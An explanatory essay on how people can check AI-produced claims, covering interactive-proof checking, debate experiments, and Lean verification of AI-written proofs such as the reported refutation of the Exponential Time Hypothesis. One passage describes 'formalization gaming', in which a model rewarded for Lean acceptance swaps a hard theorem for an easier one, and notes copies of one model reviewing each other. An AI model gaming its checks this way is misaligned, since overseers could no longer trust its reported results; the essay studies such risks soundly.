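Most people who use AI have no opponent to argue against it and no panel of judges. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse when a person could safely accept a model's claim after checking only small parts of it. The person asks for details and checks them, rejecting the claim as soon as one check fails and accepting it once enough have passed. This protects her only if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model answers.

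Suppose a conference timetable has to meet 1,000 requirements, such as having no speaker in two rooms at once, and breaks one of them. A judge who checks one requirement at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the problem, so by the rule of three she needs about 3,000 random checks to be 95% sure of finding it. But if she wrongly sees a conflict once in every 1,000 checks, she will accept a perfect timetable only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). She would face the same difficulty with an obfuscated argument that has one bad step among 1,000.

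Small checks work much better when an error affects many of them. Suppose the model claims that two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, multiply to give a third table, *C*. The judge can choose a random list *x* of zeros and ones and test whether *A*(*Bx*) equals *Cx*, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying *A* by *B*. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the test exposes it at least half the time. If she does the arithmetic correctly, five tests, each with a new random list, leave at most a 1/32 chance (about 3%) of accepting a wrong table. If she has a 98% chance of getting each test right, she will accept a correct table about 90% of the time.

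Few medical questions have this structure. A patient can ask a chatbot ten sensible questions about its diagnosis and get consistent answers even if the diagnosis is wrong. Her questions may clarify the advice, but they are not checks in Zhang's sense because nobody knows how likely they are to expose an error.

Breaking an argument into pieces can also make it harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their own method, but only with one AI model questioning another. The answers that survived questioning were more accurate for some models and tasks but not for others.

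### Missing information and missing skill

The judges in the story experiments lacked information, but they could read and reason as well as anyone once they had the right quotation. An overseer who lacks a skill, such as reading X-rays, may not understand the right evidence even when she has it.

Elasky's experiment gives some reason to think that debate can help a judge who is less skilled than the debater. In one pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself and the debater solved 62.5%, but debate improved the judge's verdicts by 14 points. Each puzzle requires finding the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. A judge that cannot find the rule may still be able to check an objection to a proposed rule, by applying the rule to an example and seeing that it fails.

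Debate is therefore likely to help when an overseer can verify the decisive point once someone shows it to her. For example, if the clinical officer's AI adviser recommends an unfamiliar drug, a critic might quote a warning in the national drug guide against giving it to patients with kidney disease. This gives her information she lacked, which she can verify by looking up the warning and checking the patient's notes. If two models disagree about whether a faint shadow on an X-ray is a tumour, they can both point to the shadow, but neither can give her the training to interpret it. She would have to decide which of them sounded more convincing, or send the image to a radiologist.

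None of these experiments used clinical officers, nurses or real patients. Researchers could run a sandwiching experiment with written cases from Kenyan clinics, using an AI adviser's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Some clinical officers would see the advice alone, some would also see a short critique from a different developer's model, and some would read a full debate. Specialists would then score their decisions, separating cases that depended on a fact the officers could look up from those that depended on clinical judgement.

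## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A skilful model may mislead the judge of a debate, but in mathematics, software can check whether a proof is correct. This became important in 2026 because AI systems proved more than people could read. Lance Fortnow, who studies the theory of computation, reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. An expert who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to read them all. Some proofs take far longer than a week to check. According to Anthropic, mathematicians spent months checking Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from 1995.

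### How a proof assistant works

Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author would proceed roughly as follows:

1. She writes the claim in Lean's formal language: if *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m* for some whole numbers *k* and *m*, then *a* + *b* = 2*j* for some whole number *j*.
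2. She gives a proof. She chooses *j* = *k* + *m* and cites the rule that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), which Lean's library already contains with its own proof.
3. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If she had chosen *j* = *k* × *m*, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

The proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author. Proof assistants also produce what de Moura calls independently checkable certificates, so nobody has to trust a single copy of the software.

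This kind of check works even for very long proofs. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The proof has 13 million lines, and a person who read one line a second without sleeping would need five months to finish it. The theorem itself fits on one line (if *n* is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ*), so people can check that line and leave the proof to the kernel.

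The kernel rejects practically every invalid proof and does not reject valid ones, so its values in the formula for an overseer's net effect are close to ideal (*c* ≈ 100%, *f* ≈ 0). OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems that the company gave it. A clinic could not use an adviser that failed so often, but a mathematician can use such a system because any proof that Lean rejects can be discarded. However, some of the October manuscripts came without a Lean proof, and people have to check those by reading them.

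Until recently, few researchers wrote formal proofs, because Lean requires a proof even of steps that people find obvious. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of a step showing that a computer can quickly carry out some simple operations on strings of zeros and ones. Fortnow left this step out when he explained the proof to human readers, but it is very complicated to formalise. AI systems now do much of the work of writing formal proofs.

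### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle can be described as *n* switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The puzzle is to determine whether some setting of the switches meets every condition.

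Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. Researchers had found faster methods, but these still took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that there is some constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*), which would make exponential growth unavoidable. Other researchers then used their conjecture to argue that many other problems are hard.

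OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT and also counts the solutions. For *n* switches and *m* conditions, its running time is

(*n* + *m*)^O(1) · 2^O(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*)

according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The symbol O hides constants that do not depend on *n* or *m*. The first part of the expression grows too slowly to matter. In the exponent of the second part, the algorithm's designer has multiplied *n* by log log *n*/√log *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. For any *c*, however small, the exponent therefore falls below *cn* once *n* is large enough, which contradicts the hypothesis.

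OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n* (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). This table shows both multipliers without their hidden constants.

| Number of switches (*n*) | Multiplier in the paper | Multiplier in the Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁵⁶ | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 0.06 | 1 |
| 2¹⁶⁷⁷⁷²¹⁶ | 0.006 | 0.14 |

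Both multipliers eventually shrink towards zero, so the weaker version is enough to refute the hypothesis. A researcher who wants to cite the faster running time has to rely on the written paper.

Nobody could have tested this result by running the algorithm, so the only possible evidence for the algorithm's speed is a proof. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so the algorithm has no practical use.

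Fortnow had not verified the proof himself, but two days after the announcement he considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. By then, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that was easier to follow but gave a somewhat slower algorithm. These proofs are a useful second check because a person who rebuilds an argument would probably notice if a step did not work. They also do not depend on how OpenAI translated the problem into Lean. Impagliazzo, Paturi and another expert, Ryan Williams, also agreed to study OpenAI's proof without payment, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

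### What people still have to check

The proof checker Lean can establish that a proof supports its formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language. Bill Gasarch considers a mistranslation between the two a greater risk than a bug in Lean (*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

Suppose someone wants to state that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. By mistake, she applies the word "prime" to the number itself as well as to the two numbers that make it up:

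*If* n *is even, greater than 2 and prime, then* n *is the sum of two primes.*

No such *n* exists, because 2 is the only even prime. The assumptions contradict each other, and in logic anything follows from a contradiction. Lean would therefore accept a short proof of this statement, as well as a proof that every such *n* equals seven. Both proofs are valid, but neither provides any information about actual even numbers.

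The author could catch this mistake by looking for one number that meets all her assumptions. She would try 4, 6 and 8, find that none of them is prime, and look at the wording again. For a more complicated statement, she could ask for a Lean proof that at least one example meets the assumptions. This check would not catch every mistake, since examples can meet a statement's assumptions even when the statement is not the one she meant to prove.

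Definitions can be wrong too. Ma (2026), in *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, shows students that the ordinary sign for an integral has at least six possible formal meanings. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis needs formal definitions of a computer, its running time and how a puzzle is written as input. If the definition of running time treated a search through all the settings as a single step, exhaustive search would count as fast, and Lean would accept a worthless refutation.

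Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, checked OpenAI's formal statement the day after the announcement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result with the slower running time. He did not need to judge the proof, so one expert could do a check that would otherwise have taken a team of experts much longer. The check still required an expert, because someone who did not know what 3-SAT is could not have done it, and someone who could not read Lean might have missed a mistake in a definition.

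Anthropic gave more of this work to AI. According to its paper, as quoted by Novaknown, AI models wrote the Lean proof, other copies of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed proof. The kernel checks the individual steps, so it does not matter there that a model reviewed its own work, but it does matter for the comparison, because copies of one model may misread a definition in the same way.

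Training may also encourage a model to get the statement wrong. If its developer rewards it whenever Lean accepts a proof, it could learn to replace a hard theorem with an easier one. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) calls this "formalization gaming". A person can prevent much of it by choosing the formal statement before the model starts work. Tests of theorem-proving ability already use fixed statements, as *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) points out.

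People should also check what a proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let a bogus proof pass. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions still revealed the problem.

A theorem can be true and have a valid Lean proof even when its written proof is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative when *x* is 0. Asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead produced a valid proof with the right factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². The Lean check showed that the theorem was true, but the original written proof was still wrong.

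Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to these equations can break down in a finite time. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires information about four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean proof requires five. The difference does not affect the main theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's estimate is wrong. But a mathematician who uses that estimate elsewhere cannot cite the Lean proof as support for it.

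### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raise a different objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

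When people wrote the proofs, solving a famous problem usually required finding an idea that others could learn and use, so a solution was a reasonably good proxy for such an idea. An AI system can produce a valid proof without anyone learning the idea behind it. Better proof checking cannot fix this, because it can happen even when every proof is correct.

People can also believe that a proof is correct without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none to offer. More recently, OpenAI solved a problem in quantum computing that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct because it reportedly has a Lean version, but expects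 to need some time to digest it.

How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the theorem. A person who only needs to know whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true can stop at the Lean proof. A researcher who used the hypothesis to argue that another problem is hard has lost the support for her conclusion, but it may still be true, and understanding the new algorithm could help her find out. The simpler proofs have already helped in this way. According to O'Donnell's paper, Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that the algorithm also gives a faster way to simulate a certain kind of theoretical computer.

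The companies acknowledge that people still have work to do to understand these proofs. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" and reports that the company asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". One way to test the medallists' concern would be to count how often later papers use the ideas in these proofs rather than only cite the results.

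### When software can check the answer

The proof checker Lean can replace an expert reader because a formal statement specifies completely what must be proved. Once people have agreed on the statement, they can accept any proof that Lean verifies, even if they could not have found or followed it themselves.

Some software meets this condition. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, engineers have used proof assistants to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a machine, so its specification can require the translation to behave exactly like the original.

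Even a simple specification can be incomplete. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification. She also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing the same number of times. Any program that meets both requirements sorts the list correctly, though she might also want to limit how long it takes.

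For other software, nobody can write down everything that matters. An engineer can prove that a hospital's booking system never gives two patients the same appointment, but not that patients will find it easy to use. Gasarch's mother asked him whether AI could fix her answering machine and then have Lean verify that it worked. Lean could verify the machine's program, but someone would still have to call and leave a message to find out whether the microphone was broken.

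Engineers can specify only some parts of medical software. In Utah, for example, Doctronic could try to prove that the software that sends out renewals never changes a dose or renews a drug outside the approved list. It could not prove that a patient should still be taking the drug, because no formal definition of when a drug is still appropriate covers every patient.

To prove that a child has pneumonia, doctors would need rules that cover every form of the disease and every illness that resembles it, as well as a complete and accurate description of the child, and they have neither. A proof checker such as Lean could confirm that a nurse's decision to give an antibiotic follows from the IMCI chart and her count of 55 breaths a minute. But the proof would still be valid if she had miscounted or if the child only had a virus.
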